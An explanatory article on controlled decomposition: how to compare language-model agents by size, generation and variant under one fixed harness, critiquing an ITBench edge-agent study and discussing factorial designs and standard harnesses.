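# Controlled decomposition: comparing language-model agents by size, generation and variant under one fixed tool workflow

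## What an agent's score depends on

Controlled decomposition is a method for finding out why one language model does better than another as an agent. The name comes from Wang and Woisetschläger's *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026), a study of models small enough to run on local devices. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools over several steps, for example to search a log, read the results and search again. This software is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold.

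Agent benchmarks give such a system a set of tasks and report the share it completes. As Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, this score measures the harness and the model working together. It can be mistaken for a property of the model because tables print it next to the model's name. Looking closely at one run helps show how much of a score could come from either.

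### One run, step by step

Wang and Woisetschläger describe a run, short enough to follow from start to finish, in which an agent has to name the service that made a company's cloud bill jump one day.

Before the model does anything, the harness assembles its prompt, and the user's request is only a small part of that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex supplies general instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, a note on which files the agent may touch, and the current folder, followed by the user's request. Prompts differ a good deal between harnesses. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts for tool use. One, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, is about 200 words long and specifies only an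 output format. The other, from a general-purpose harness named smolagents, is about 2,000 words long and adds worked examples, a planning procedure and a step for revising the plan.

In the cloud-bill run, the model's first output is a request to call a cost-analysis tool, passing it the billing data, the date of the jump and an account identifier. The model chooses the tool and the arguments, but it can only propose the call because it cannot run anything itself.

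The harness has to recognise the proposal as a valid tool call and carry it out. The tool protocol defines which tools exist, how the model must write a call, how many calls it may make in one turn and how results are returned. Wang and Woisetschläger's harness allows one call per turn and returns its result before the model acts again. The largest commercial models usually send calls through a structured channel provided by their developers. Smaller and open models often write the call into their ordinary output as JSON, a text format for structured data, and the harness has to extract it with a parser. If the JSON contains a stray comma, a strict parser records a failed call, while a permissive one repairs the text and continues. Zhu and colleagues observe that the same model output can therefore end a run under one harness and lead to a success under another.

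In this run the call goes through. The tool returns two candidates, Amazon's file storage service S3 and Lambda, its service for running programs, with evidence from the days in question. That information comes from the environment, which is the files and records the agent acts on, but the harness controls how the model sees it. The harness may pass on the tool's output in full or shorten it, and it may label the output as a tool result or just add it to one long conversation.

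Such choices matter much more after a hundred calls than after one. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can handle at once, and a long run can fill it. Some harnesses then drop the oldest material. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once the conversation passes a set length. A model can fail a long task because the harness discarded an early observation, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether this or poor reasoning caused the failure.

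The model has two candidates and could answer immediately, but it decides on its own to check by calling the tool again with a narrower date range and a filter for the candidates. The result confirms S3, and the model writes "S3" as its final answer.

The run ends there because the model has stopped calling tools. Runs ordinarily end this way, but every harness also needs a maximum number of steps, tokens or seconds for those that don't end by themselves. Wang and Woisetschläger set theirs at 12 steps. A model that would have found the culprit on the fourteenth step therefore fails, though it would have succeeded under a higher limit.

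The last factor is the scorer, the program or judge model that turns the agent's output into a score. Here it only has to compare "S3" with the recorded cause. Other tasks can be scored in more than one way. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight. A scorer that reads the transcript, the full record of the run, may accept that statement, while one that checks the outcome looks for a reservation in the database.

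All these steps depend on the runtime, which includes the serving software and hardware, the numerical precision, the time limits and the decoding settings. One of these settings is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Identical model weights can behave differently under different serving programs. Zhu and colleagues consider this tolerable when a model answers a single question. In an agent run, a small divergence at one step can produce a different tool call, which changes everything after it.

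Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the division of labour in symbols. If M is the model and H the harness, the agent is H[M], and at step t

y_t ~ M( · | c_t ).

Here c_t is the context that the harness prepares from the task, earlier observations and its own stored notes, and y_t is the model's proposal, sampled from the model's probability distribution given c_t. The model's only role is to produce y_t. The harness and the environment then turn y_t into an action and the consequences of that action into c_{t+1}.

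Researchers differ on what counts as part of the model. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle physics, include the temperature and similar settings, while Zhu and colleagues count them as part of what surrounds the model. Their convention suits comparisons between models better, because an experimenter can easily change the temperature but not what the developer trained.

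Developers' announcements show how many such conditions a table of scores depends on. When Alibaba Cloud released the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026, its footnote for one test of command-line work listed the harness, a three-hour time limit, 32 processors, 48 gigabytes of memory, a temperature of 1.0 and an average over five runs. The software-repair scores in the same table came from a different, internal harness. For a third test, Alibaba changed the judge model because the official one was no longer available.

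### Size, generation and variant

The models can also differ in several ways at once. Alibaba's Qwen family is a good example, because the company releases so many versions.

Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The Qwen3 generation includes six ordinary, or "dense", models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). If all else is equal, the change in score from the 8-billion to the 32-billion model is a size effect. However, models within one generation can also differ in other ways. The two smallest Qwen3 models have a context window of about 32,000 tokens and the other four have 128,000, so moving from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters also gives an agent much more room for its history.

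Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models because, unlike dense models, they use only some of their parameters for each token. Each model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, with 8 chosen per token in each layer. The model has 30.5 billion parameters in total, but only 3.3 billion are active for any one token. The "30B" and "A3B" in its name are these two figures, rounded.

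Total parameters largely determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes. The two counts can rank models in opposite orders. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more total parameters than the dense Qwen3.5-27B but about a ninth as many active ones. Anyone who reports a size effect between these two models has to specify which count they mean, and the models also differ in architecture.

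A generation is a release in the family's sequence, and a generation effect is the change in score between older and newer releases of similar size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen4-35B-A3B are convenient to compare because they have the same nominal total and active parameter counts. The newest came out in December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists a mix of two attention mechanisms that saves memory on long inputs, additional embeddings, and training that emphasises sustained knowledge work. A generation effect therefore measures several changes together. It can show how much upgrading affects scores on a given set of tasks, but not which change was responsible.

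Newer releases can also make "the same settings" hard to define. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, whereas Qwen4-35B-A3B has four levels of reasoning effort and an off switch. The settings correspond when reasoning is off in both models, but when it is on, the experimenter has to choose one of the four levels, and the older model has no corresponding levels to guide the choice.

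Size and generation often change together, and their effects can then hide each other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B outperforms Qwen3-235B-A22B, an older model with more than six times as many parameters, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*. The gap between the two models combines any gain from the newer generation with any loss from the smaller size. Separating these effects requires a third model that matches one of the two in size and the other in generation.

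A variant is a version of similar size and generation that the developer trained or set up differently. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, the coding counterpart of the general-purpose Qwen3-30B-A3B, has the same 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters. According to Qwen's model card, it also has a specially designed function-call format. A parser written for the general model's format may reject the coder's calls, which would lower its score as an agent for reasons unrelated to its coding ability. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding specialist trained with feedback from executable environments, has 80 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Comparing it with Qwen3-30B-A3B does not isolate the effect of variant, because the two models differ in total size as well as training.

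### Fifteen points and four possible causes

Suppose a team tests model A, which solves 40 of 100 tasks, and some months later tests model B, which solves 55. Between the two tests, the team improved its harness by adding a worked example to the prompt, making the parser repair small mistakes in tool calls, and raising the step limit from 12 to 24. The scores alone can't show whether B is the better model, because the harness changes could also explain the gain.

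If the contributions simply add up, the difference is

15 = (effect of the model) + (effect of the prompt) + (effect of the parser) + (effect of the extra steps).

The observed scores, 40 for A and 55 for B, show only the combined effect of replacing A with B and changing the harness. B may be 15 points better than A, with the harness changes adding nothing. Or the prompt may have added 5 points, the parser 8 and the extra steps 7, which would make B 5 points worse than A. If a company kept the old harness and replaced A with B, its score would rise from 40 to 55 in the first case but fall to 35 in the second.

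The prompt, the parser and the step limit are confounds here, meaning that they change together with the factor under study, so nobody can tell their effects from its effect. Repeating both tests a thousand times would reduce the uncertainty due to chance and could make the team very sure of the 15 points, but it wouldn't tell them anything more about the source of those points. Reading the transcripts would help somewhat. It might show that eight of A's runs broke off at a malformed tool call, but not whether those runs would otherwise have reached the right answer. The factors may also interact, so that their contributions don't simply add up. For example, a run that the new parser keeps from breaking off may need the extra steps to finish.

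Even a careful experimenter can change more than the model without meaning to. Codex has separate instructions for different models and loads the set for the model in use unless the user supplies others. Changing the model therefore also changes part of the prompt, as Bolin notes, even if the experimenter edits only the model's name in the settings. Wang and Woisetschläger regard changes to prompts, tool behaviour and stopping rules alongside the model as a common confound in papers on agents.

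The remedy is to run both models through one fixed tool workflow, with the same tasks, prompt, tools, parser, step limit, runtime and scorer, and to choose models that differ in only one of size, generation or variant. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the wing section changes between runs.

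## The study that named the design

Wang and Woisetschläger wanted to know how much an agent loses when it runs on a small computer on site instead of calling a large model in the cloud. Such on-site hardware, known as the "edge", ranges from factory controllers to compact servers in a company's own building. An agent there keeps private data local, avoids the round trip to a data centre and still works when the connection drops. But limits on memory, power and response time often restrict it to a model of around 8 billion parameters or fewer. If quality rose steadily with size, an operator could simply run the largest model that fits.

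The researchers split the problem into three questions: how reliability varies with size, whether newer generations of similar size consistently do better, and at which sizes coder models beat general-purpose ones. They studied these questions in three families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and those of the French company Mistral, to see whether any pattern repeats.

### Why every model got the same prompt

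Wang and Woisetschläger worried mainly about the confound described above, in which researchers change the workflow at the same time as the model. They gave every model the same prompt, even where a different wording might have helped, and decided against the common response of giving each model the prompt that suits it best.

They give three reasons for not tuning the prompt to each model. First, tuning would make the scores less comparable. If a team spends a week on one model's prompt and an afternoon on another's, part of the difference in score comes from the team's effort. Second, they wanted results that apply broadly in practice, which a prompt polished for one model would not give. Third, they wanted to expose cases where a model transfers badly to a given runtime, which careful tuning could hide.

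The paper's reasons for fixing the workflow are not fully consistent. It attributes differences under a fixed workflow mainly to the models' capability. But if the setup is also meant to expose models that fit the workflow badly, a low score can come from poor fit as well as low capability. The failure data, discussed below, suggest that poor fit matters a good deal for one of the three model families.

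### The tasks

All the tasks come from ITBench, IBM's benchmark of IT operations work. Some are site reliability engineering (SRE) tasks, which involve keeping online services running. The project's code repository, itbench-hub (2025), gives the example of a high error rate in a checkout service. The rest are financial operations (FinOps) tasks, which deal with the cost of computing.

The agent gets much more information in an SRE task than in a FinOps task. For each SRE task, IBM Research's *ITBench-Lite*, an offline subset of the benchmark, supplies a frozen snapshot of a cluster of machines in which the benchmark's developers had deliberately caused a fault. The snapshot contains alerts, performance measurements, logs, records of how requests travelled between services, and the state of each component, and the agent has to find the component at fault. A FinOps task starts from little more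 than a date and an account identifier, which point to an anomaly in synthetic billing data, and the agent has to name the resource responsible.

These tasks were hard for the leading models of 2025. Jha and colleagues reported in *ITBench* that agents built on such models resolved 11.4% of SRE scenarios and 25.8% of FinOps scenarios, not counting anomaly detection, which they scored separately.

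Wang and Woisetschläger used 35 SRE tasks and 25 FinOps tasks, each with a recorded root cause. ITBench-Lite also has 35 SRE scenarios but only 15 FinOps ones, so at least ten of the FinOps tasks must have come from elsewhere. Wang and Woisetschläger do not name the release they used.

### What each control is for

The harness has four kinds of tools. Some retrieve evidence such as logs, request records and alerts. Others look up a component and its neighbours in the network of services, or check the paths between components. A third group summarises and ranks the candidate causes, and a fourth breaks down a cost anomaly. The authors kept the set small because extra tools make runs vary more and let one mistake lead to others, but they included enough for a model to settle ambiguous cases. They wanted the model to gather evidence, test alternatives and then give a short answer that a program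 can check. Most of the surprising errors they saw occurred when one of these stages failed, for example when a model found plausible evidence but did not narrow down the candidates.

Limiting models to one tool call per turn makes transcripts comparable, because a "step" would mean something different if one model batched its calls and another sent them singly. In the S3 run described earlier, the first result arrived before the model made its second call, so a reader can see that the model was checking a lead. The rule may disadvantage models that are good at batching calls, but the study has no comparison to show how much.

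The 12-step limit represents the tight computing budget of an edge device, and the authors describe it as conservative and in line with common practice. The S3 run made only two calls before answering, but a model that keeps making failed calls can use all twelve steps.

A temperature of 0.2 makes token sampling fairly predictable but leaves some randomness. To average this out, the authors ran each model with three random seeds, the starting values for the random choices, and reported means with standard deviations. They also kept the task order, timeouts and number of parallel runs constant. The benchmark runner saved the task list and a trace of every task, so anyone with those files can recompute the averages.

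Every model ran through the same local endpoint on one NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell graphics card, so the response times are comparable with each other. Response times on a factory controller would differ, because the card is far more powerful than most edge hardware. The authors call their setup a proxy for a real deployment.

The scorer was ITBench's root-cause evaluator, again with identical processing for every model. itbench-hub's *ITBench Evaluations* describes the public version. For a FinOps task, it checks the name and type of the resource against the recorded answer and gives a score of 0 or 1. If the agent has replied in plain text, a language model first extracts the resource. For an SRE task, a judge model decides whether the agent identified the right component and can also grade the reasoning. The toolkit repairs malformed JSON where it can, so a stray comma in the final answer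 won't necessarily lower the score. Wang and Woisetschläger don't say which judge model they used or which of the several SRE measures they counted as accuracy.

### Size and speed

Accuracy tends to rise with size in all three families, but some mid-sized models match or beat larger ones. The clearest case is the Qwen coder models, whose 7-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions share the highest accuracy in the study.

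| Model | Accuracy | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 7B | 33.9% | 1.45 s |
| Qwen Coder 14B | 33.9% | 3.35 s |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 33.9% | 6.22 s |
| Phi4 Mini 3.8B | 28.6% | 27 s |
| Qwen 3B | 28.3% | 7.6 s |

On these tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model takes 4.3 times as long as the 8-billion-parameter model and gets no more of them right. This result is useful to an operator who can fit only the smaller model.

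The study is weaker evidence about size in general, because the benchmark leaves little room to separate the three models. The best scores are around 56–63% on FinOps tasks and only 6–10% on SRE tasks. The authors note that FinOps performance levels off early for many models, while SRE stays hard even for the stronger ones. If most tasks are either easy enough for a 7-billion-parameter model or too hard for a 32-billion-parameter one, the models' scores will differ little, even if the larger model would do better on tasks of medium difficulty.

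The table also shows that smaller models aren't always faster. Qwen 3B took about five times as long per task as Qwen Coder 7B, although a smaller model normally needs less time per token. It presumably took more steps or wrote more at each step. Wang and Woisetschläger plotted accuracy against both time and number of steps to separate these causes. They found that some models were slow because each step took a long time, and others because they took many steps. A faster model would help with the first problem, and a tighter step limit with the second.

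### Generation

The difference between generations is largest in the Phi family. Phi 3.5 and Phi4 Mini both have 3.8 billion parameters, which makes them a good pair for comparing generations. Phi 3.5 scored close to zero, while Phi4 Mini reached 28.6%, the best result of any Phi model. Qwen's models of around 7 billion parameters do not improve steadily from one release to the next. The authors conclude that a newer model is not necessarily a better agent.

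Phi 3.5 may have scored near zero because it couldn't work out the causes of these incidents, or because it couldn't use this set of tools in this format. An operator who plans to keep the workflow can ignore the distinction, since the model is useless to them either way. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what Microsoft improved between the two releases, because better tool calling alone could produce much of the increase in score.

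### Coder models

At 3 billion parameters, Qwen's coder model did no better than the general-purpose one, or slightly worse. It did much better at 7 billion and kept an advantage at 14 and 32 billion. Because the variant effect changed with size, a team that tested only one pair would have dismissed coder training for agents if it chose the 3-billion pair and recommended it if it chose the 7-billion pair.

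Wang and Woisetschläger suggest that coder training helps little until a model can use tools reliably. This fits the Qwen results, but they did not test it separately, for instance by measuring tool use on its own and checking whether it predicts the coder advantage.

They also report that much of the gain came from SRE tasks, which they take as a sign that coder models are better at weighing evidence from many sources. But the best SRE scores are about 10% at most, so even the strongest model solved only three or four of the 35 tasks in an average run. A coder model that went from zero to the top of that range would gain about three and a half tasks. That could easily decide a comparison in this study, but it is weak evidence of what coder training teaches.

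The comparison within the Mistral family is less controlled. The study compares Mistral, Mixtral, Codestral, Ministral and Mistral Nemo, and describes a similar pattern in which coder models improve at certain sizes. But these models also differ in architecture and size. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, Codestral's open release has 22 billion parameters and Mistral Nemo has 12 billion. A difference between Codestral and Nemo therefore combines the effects of coder training and nearly twice the size. Only the Qwen models, with a coder and a general version at each of several sizes, allow a clean estimate of the variant effect.

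### Cost tasks and reliability tasks

The gap between FinOps and SRE tasks is larger than most differences between models in the same family. FinOps tasks were easier in every experiment, whichever model property the authors varied. The Qwen models solved an average of 49.7% of FinOps tasks and 5.9% of SRE tasks.

Wang and Woisetschläger attribute this to the nature of the work. Billing data are structured, and the agent mainly has to find a pattern in them. In an SRE task, it has to combine logs, alerts and the system's layout, then decide between competing explanations. Their account is plausible, and Jha and colleagues found the same order with different agents.

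The tools may also contribute. In the S3 run, the cost tool did most of the analysis, and the model only had to choose between two candidates and check. The SRE tools described in the paper mostly retrieve material that the model has to interpret. If the S3 run is typical, the FinOps score partly measures how good the cost tool is. This would also help explain why FinOps scores level off early, since a larger model adds little once the tool has done the difficult part.

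A combined score can mislead a company whose workload has a different mix of tasks. A model with a good overall score may get nearly all its successes from billing questions and be almost useless when a service goes down. The authors advise choosing a model separately for each kind of work.

### How the runs failed

The authors divide failures into two groups. In a semantic failure, the model finishes the run but gives the wrong answer. In an execution failure, a tool error or the step limit prevents it from finishing properly. They argue that benchmarks should treat this split as a main result because the two kinds need different remedies. An operator can detect a broken run at once and pass the task to another model or a person, but can't detect a confident wrong answer until somebody checks it.

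The table below gives each family's average accuracy and the main causes of failure as a share of failed runs. The last column adds together tool errors, runs that reached the step limit and runs with both.

| Family | Tasks | Accuracy | Wrong answer | Tool error or step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | FinOps | 49.7% | 90.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | SRE | 5.9% | 89.3% | 10.3% |
| Phi | FinOps | 35.5% | 43.0% | 53.7% |
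| Phi | SRE | 1.3% | 30.1% | 68.2% |
| Mistral | FinOps | 33.3% | 58.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral | SRE | 2.2% | 52.9% | 46.2% |

Qwen models nearly always finished, and when they failed, they had chosen the wrong cause. Phi models failed more often by not finishing. Wang and Woisetschläger say the same of Mistral, but their figures don't support this, since wrong answers make up more than half of Mistral's failures on both kinds of task.

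The paper does not compare the models on only the runs that reached an answer, but these figures allow it. On FinOps tasks, 35.5% of Phi's runs were correct and 64.5% failed. Wrong answers made up 43.0% of those failures, or 27.7% of all its runs, so Phi reached an answer in about 63% of runs, and about 56% of those answers were right. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 52%. Qwen's 14-point lead over Phi on these tasks therefore comes entirely from runs that Phi did not complete.

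This does not show that Phi is as good as Qwen at diagnosing costs. The runs that Phi completed may have been the easier ones, and the averages pool strong models with very weak ones such as Phi 3.5. Qwen stays ahead on SRE tasks even among completed runs, with roughly 7% correct against Phi's 4%. But the FinOps result shows how much of a gap between families can arise from how the models interact with the harness. Some of the broken runs might have succeeded with a more forgiving parser or a prompt that explained the tools differently, while others might have ended in wrong answers.

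### A problem with the denominators

Some of the reported accuracies don't match the stated number of tasks. Sixty tasks and three seeds make 180 runs per model. If each run counts equally, 51 successes give 28.3% and 52 give 28.9%, so no number of successes gives the 28.6% reported for Phi4 Mini.

The top score is hard to reconcile as well. Suppose one model had matched both the best FinOps score in the study, about 63%, and the best SRE score, about 10%. It would have solved

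0.63 × 25 + 0.10 × 35 = 19.25

of the 60 tasks, or 32.1%. The Qwen coder models are supposed to have reached 33.9%.

Perhaps the scorer could not handle a few of the tasks and scored only 56. Then 16 successes would give 28.6%, 19 would give 33.9%, and 14 would give the 25.0% reported for the best Mistral model. The total would also match 25 FinOps tasks plus 31 SRE tasks. But no number of successes out of 56 gives Qwen 3B's 28.3%, so the number of scored tasks would have to differ between models. That would break the study's rule that every model faces the same tasks.

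Alternatively, the reported figures may be averages of the two domain scores with equal weight. For example, 40 successes in 75 FinOps runs and 4 in 105 SRE runs would give 28.6%. All the reported figures can be produced this way, but this is weak evidence because such averages can produce almost any percentage. Each FinOps task would then count 1.4 times as much as an SRE task, which favours models that are better at FinOps tasks.

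The paper describes neither procedure, so settling the matter would require the saved task lists and traces. The uncertainty does not affect the large contrasts, such as those between Phi 3.5 and Phi4 Mini or between FinOps and SRE, as much as the small ones. The best Qwen models lead the best Phi model by 5.3 points, or about three tasks out of 60, and three seeds cannot show whether that lead would hold with a different choice of tasks.

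### How far the results reach

Wang and Woisetschläger warn against treating their results as a general ranking of model families, because they used only one benchmark and one prompt template. The template matters most for the models that failed to finish their runs. Without testing a second template, nobody can tell how much of Phi's disadvantage would remain under instructions that suited it better. Wang and Woisetschläger propose repeating the method in other areas, such as security operations, and studying how tool design affects performance.

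The models are also old by now. The sizes of the Qwen coder models match those of Qwen2.5-Coder, which came out before the Qwen3 generation, and Alibaba has released several newer sets of models since then. Scores on this kind of work have risen a lot. In May 2026, frontier models still scored below 50% on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a newer test of SRE tasks built on the ITBench data, but the best models in Wang and Woisetschläger's study had reached only about 10% on SRE tasks. The two tests differ in setup as well as models, so this comparison is itself uncontrolled. An operator choosing a model today would have to run the experiment again with current ones, and the advantage of the 7-billion-parameter coder might not reappear.

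## What a comparison under one workflow can establish

Newer models are one reason why the advantage of the 7-billion-parameter coder might not reappear. A different harness is another, even with the same models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use a notation that makes this easier to discuss. They write B(M,H) for the benchmark score of model M under harness H. If a study runs every model under one harness, H*, the difference between two models is

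B(M2,H*) − B(M1,H*).

If the tasks, scorer and runtime also stay the same, only the change of model or chance can explain this difference. But the difference is still measured under H*, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that a ranking obtained this way holds only under that harness. Under another harness, the same change of model might gain more points, gain fewer or lose some.

### Two models and two harnesses

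Suppose a small and a large model of the same generation each attempt 100 tasks under two harnesses. Harness A has a strict parser, and harness B repairs malformed tool calls. The scores are invented.

| | Harness A | Harness B | Gain from using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Large model | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| Size effect | 15 | 7 | |

A researcher who uses harness A correctly reports a size effect of 15 points, and one who uses harness B correctly reports 7. The results may differ because the small model often writes malformed calls, which harness B repairs, while the large model rarely writes them. A harness that did part of the diagnosis could also shrink the size effect.

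Suppose a team tests the small model in harness A and later the large model in harness B, and the score rises 17 points, from 40 to 57. The team could split this gain between size and harness by imagining the changes one at a time. If the model changes first, the score goes from 40 to 55 and then to 57, which gives 15 points to size and 2 to the harness. If the harness changes first, the score goes from 40 to 50 and then to 57, which gives 10 points to the harness and 7 to size. Both calculations are correct, so the share that comes from size has no single value.

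This happens because the two factors interact. The interaction is the difference between the two size effects, 7 − 15 = −8. The gains from the harness differ by the same amount, 2 − 10 = −8. If the effects had added up, the large model in B would have scored 40 + 15 + 10 = 65, but it scored 8 points less.

The size effect is 11 points averaged over both harnesses, and the harness effect is 6 points averaged over both models. These averages, which statisticians call main effects, add up to 17 points. They are convenient summaries, but neither harness produced a size effect of 11, and adding a third harness would probably change that average.

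For larger tables, Zhang and colleagues calculate in *When Agents Fail* how far each pairing departs from what the averages predict:

residual = score of the pair − average for the model − average for the harness + overall average.

For the large model in B, this is 57 − 56 − 53.5 + 50.5 = −2. The small model in A also gets −2, and the other two pairings get +2. Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to the share of runs that end normally with a result the scorer can read, but it also works for task scores.

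The large model scores higher under both harnesses here, so an interaction doesn't always change a ranking. If the small model had scored 60 under B, the ranking would have reversed, as it did in some comparisons that Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran.

### One factor at a time or every combination

Size, generation and variant can interact in the same way, even if the harness never changes. Suppose a researcher starts with a small, older, general-purpose model. The smallest plan compares it with a larger model, a newer model and a coder model, each differing from the starting model in one property, for a total of four models. For n factors with k levels each, a one-factor-at-a-time plan needs n(k − 1) + 1 trials, according to *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003). A crossed design runs every combination, here 2 × 2 × 2 =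 8 models.

The four-model plan gives one estimate each for size, generation and variant, but each estimate applies only to the starting model. Every other model differs from the starting model in just one property, so the researcher can't tell how the properties' effects combine. For example, a plan that started from Qwen's general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model would miss the coder advantage that Wang and Woisetschläger found at 7 billion parameters.

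In *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989), the statistician George Box illustrates the problem with rabbits. An experimenter puts a doe in a hutch and gets no young, then replaces her with a buck and again gets none. Only putting both in the hutch produces a litter. Box also describes an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF. Changing only the heat treatment raised a bearing's relative life from 18 to 21, and changing only how closely the outer ring's groove fits the balls raised it from 18 to 23. Adding the two gains would give 26, but bearings with both changes reached 106. Box suspects that the industry missed this for decades because most engineers changed one factor at a time.

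A crossed design needs more combinations, but it makes better use of each run. Suppose a researcher can run a benchmark eight times. With four models, each gets two runs, and each effect compares two runs with two others. With eight models, each gets one run, but each main effect compares four runs with four others, which halves the variance of the estimate. The gain in efficiency can be large when there are many factors. The protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a single trial of five parts of a care programme with 512 participants, where five separate trials would need 2,560.

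This reduction in runs applies to main effects. According to the medical guide *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, detecting an interaction takes a larger sample, and one trial generally can't serve both aims well. In the 2 × 2 example, the interaction is the difference between two differences, so the noise in all four scores adds up without being averaged. Its standard error is therefore twice that of a main effect, and detecting an interaction as large as a given main effect takes four times as many runs.

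The number of combinations also grows quickly with each added factor. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components that a harness can switch on or off. Testing every combination would have required 16 configurations, so the researchers started from a planned half. With those eight, they could separate the main effects from interactions between two components, but they couldn't separate all of those interactions from each other. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran every combination of five factors because testing one at a time would have hidden the interactions. This took 432 configurations with five runs each, or 2,160 runs per task.

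Changing one factor at a time is still reasonable for someone, such as an engineer tuning one agent, who wants a better system and doesn't need to explain the improvement. Frey and colleagues simulated an adaptive version, which keeps each change that helps before trying the next, on data from 27 full factorial experiments in engineering. It tended to improve the system more than a balanced set of trials did when random error was small or interactions between factors were strong. But as Frey and colleagues note, this method largely rules out randomising the order of trials, so a change over time can look like the effect of a factor. In agent research, this could happen if a provider updated a hosted model partway through the trials.

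Researchers who study models can write any prompt they need, but they also usually can't train a missing model. For example, a developer may have released a small general-purpose model, a small coder and a large general-purpose model, but no large coder. The three scores give one size effect and one variant effect, but calculating the interaction requires the large coder's score. Researchers can assume that the interaction is zero, but under the same assumption the predicted bearing life would have been 26. Even the large experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues varies the model only by size in its main part, using three Qwen3.5 models. It can show how size interacts with the time limit, but not with generation or coder training.

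### The case for a standard harness

Zhu and colleagues want researchers to agree on a standard harness for comparing models, rather than only fixing the harness within each study. Most agent benchmarks currently come with their own prompts, memory and parsers. Zhu and colleagues base their proposal on the control of variables, which they illustrate with a wind tunnel.

A wind tunnel makes the contribution of the wing shape measurable, though it doesn't reproduce real flight. Graphics card tests follow the same principle. A card can't run without a processor, memory and drivers, so testers put every card on the same platform and don't compare scores across platforms. Zhu and colleagues also use a weaker analogy, comparing agents to racing cars. Racing rules restrict the chassis, fuel and tyres, but teams still compete on aerodynamics, so lap times don't isolate the engine's contribution.

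Their proposal leaves each benchmark free to choose its tasks and tools. It fixes how the harness calls the model, stores the history and handles tool calls, and it requires an environment that researchers can reset to the same state. Without that reset, the same model could score differently on another day. The web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp, for example, uses the live web. BrowseComp-Plus replaced the live web with saved pages and found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

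To keep the standard current, Zhu and colleagues suggest numbering its versions, discussing each revision publicly, and not comparing scores directly across versions. They recommend smolagents as the reference harness. This is practical because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models on several benchmarks, has already used a harness based on smolagents.

Zhu and colleagues sharply distinguish evaluating models from evaluating products. A model evaluation measures which model contributes more under a fixed harness, while a product evaluation measures which complete agent works best. They therefore think companies should keep improving their own harnesses. But products such as Claude Code and Codex make poor standards for comparing models, because their developers tuned them for their own models. The comparison would partly test how well a competitor's model works with software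 designed for another model. Zhu and colleagues also consider the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to models, insufficient because it doesn't standardize prompts, memory or planning.

Their argument is convincing as a criticism of comparisons that change the model and the harness together. A standard harness also keeps the number of runs down. Testing thirty models takes thirty sets of runs, and researchers can add a new model without repeating the earlier runs, as long as the harness version and the rest of the setup stay the same.

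But even with a standard harness, the measured difference would still depend on the harness. In the 2 × 2 example, the 15-point and 7-point differences both come from properly controlled comparisons, and if A became the standard, everyone would report 15. Zhu and colleagues also go too far when they allow researchers to substitute their own harnesses and still compare scores directly, provided the harnesses share the same model interface, handling of tool calls and memory format. Those conditions leave out the prompt, which they describe as an important source of differences.

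### Two objections

The first objection is that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues raise it, although they accept fixed harnesses as a valid method. For example, the smolagents harness uses a model's structured channel for tool calls if there is one, and otherwise extracts JSON from the model's text. The rule is the same for every model, but models without the channel have an additional way to fail. Making every model write JSON in its text would disadvantage those with the channel, since their developers trained them to use it.

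Zhu and colleagues reply that researchers only need to commit to each choice and apply it identically to every model, and can revise it if evidence shows a problem. This prevents anyone from adjusting the harness to help a favourite, but a harness applied identically can still suit one model better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to publish the full configuration and, where possible, measure the interaction between model and harness. The smallest experiment they accept for measuring it is a 2 × 2 design, with two models and two harnesses that differ in some way likely to matter.

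Running each model in its native harness would still mix the two effects, as the 17 points did, because the comparison would become B(M2,H2) − B(M1,H1). A model's native harness is also not always its best. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), native harnesses won 10 of 20 comparisons against one shared harness and 6 of 20 against another. In *ClawsBench* (2026), native harnesses led by 2 to 29 points, but this lead largely disappeared once every harness got extra instructions.

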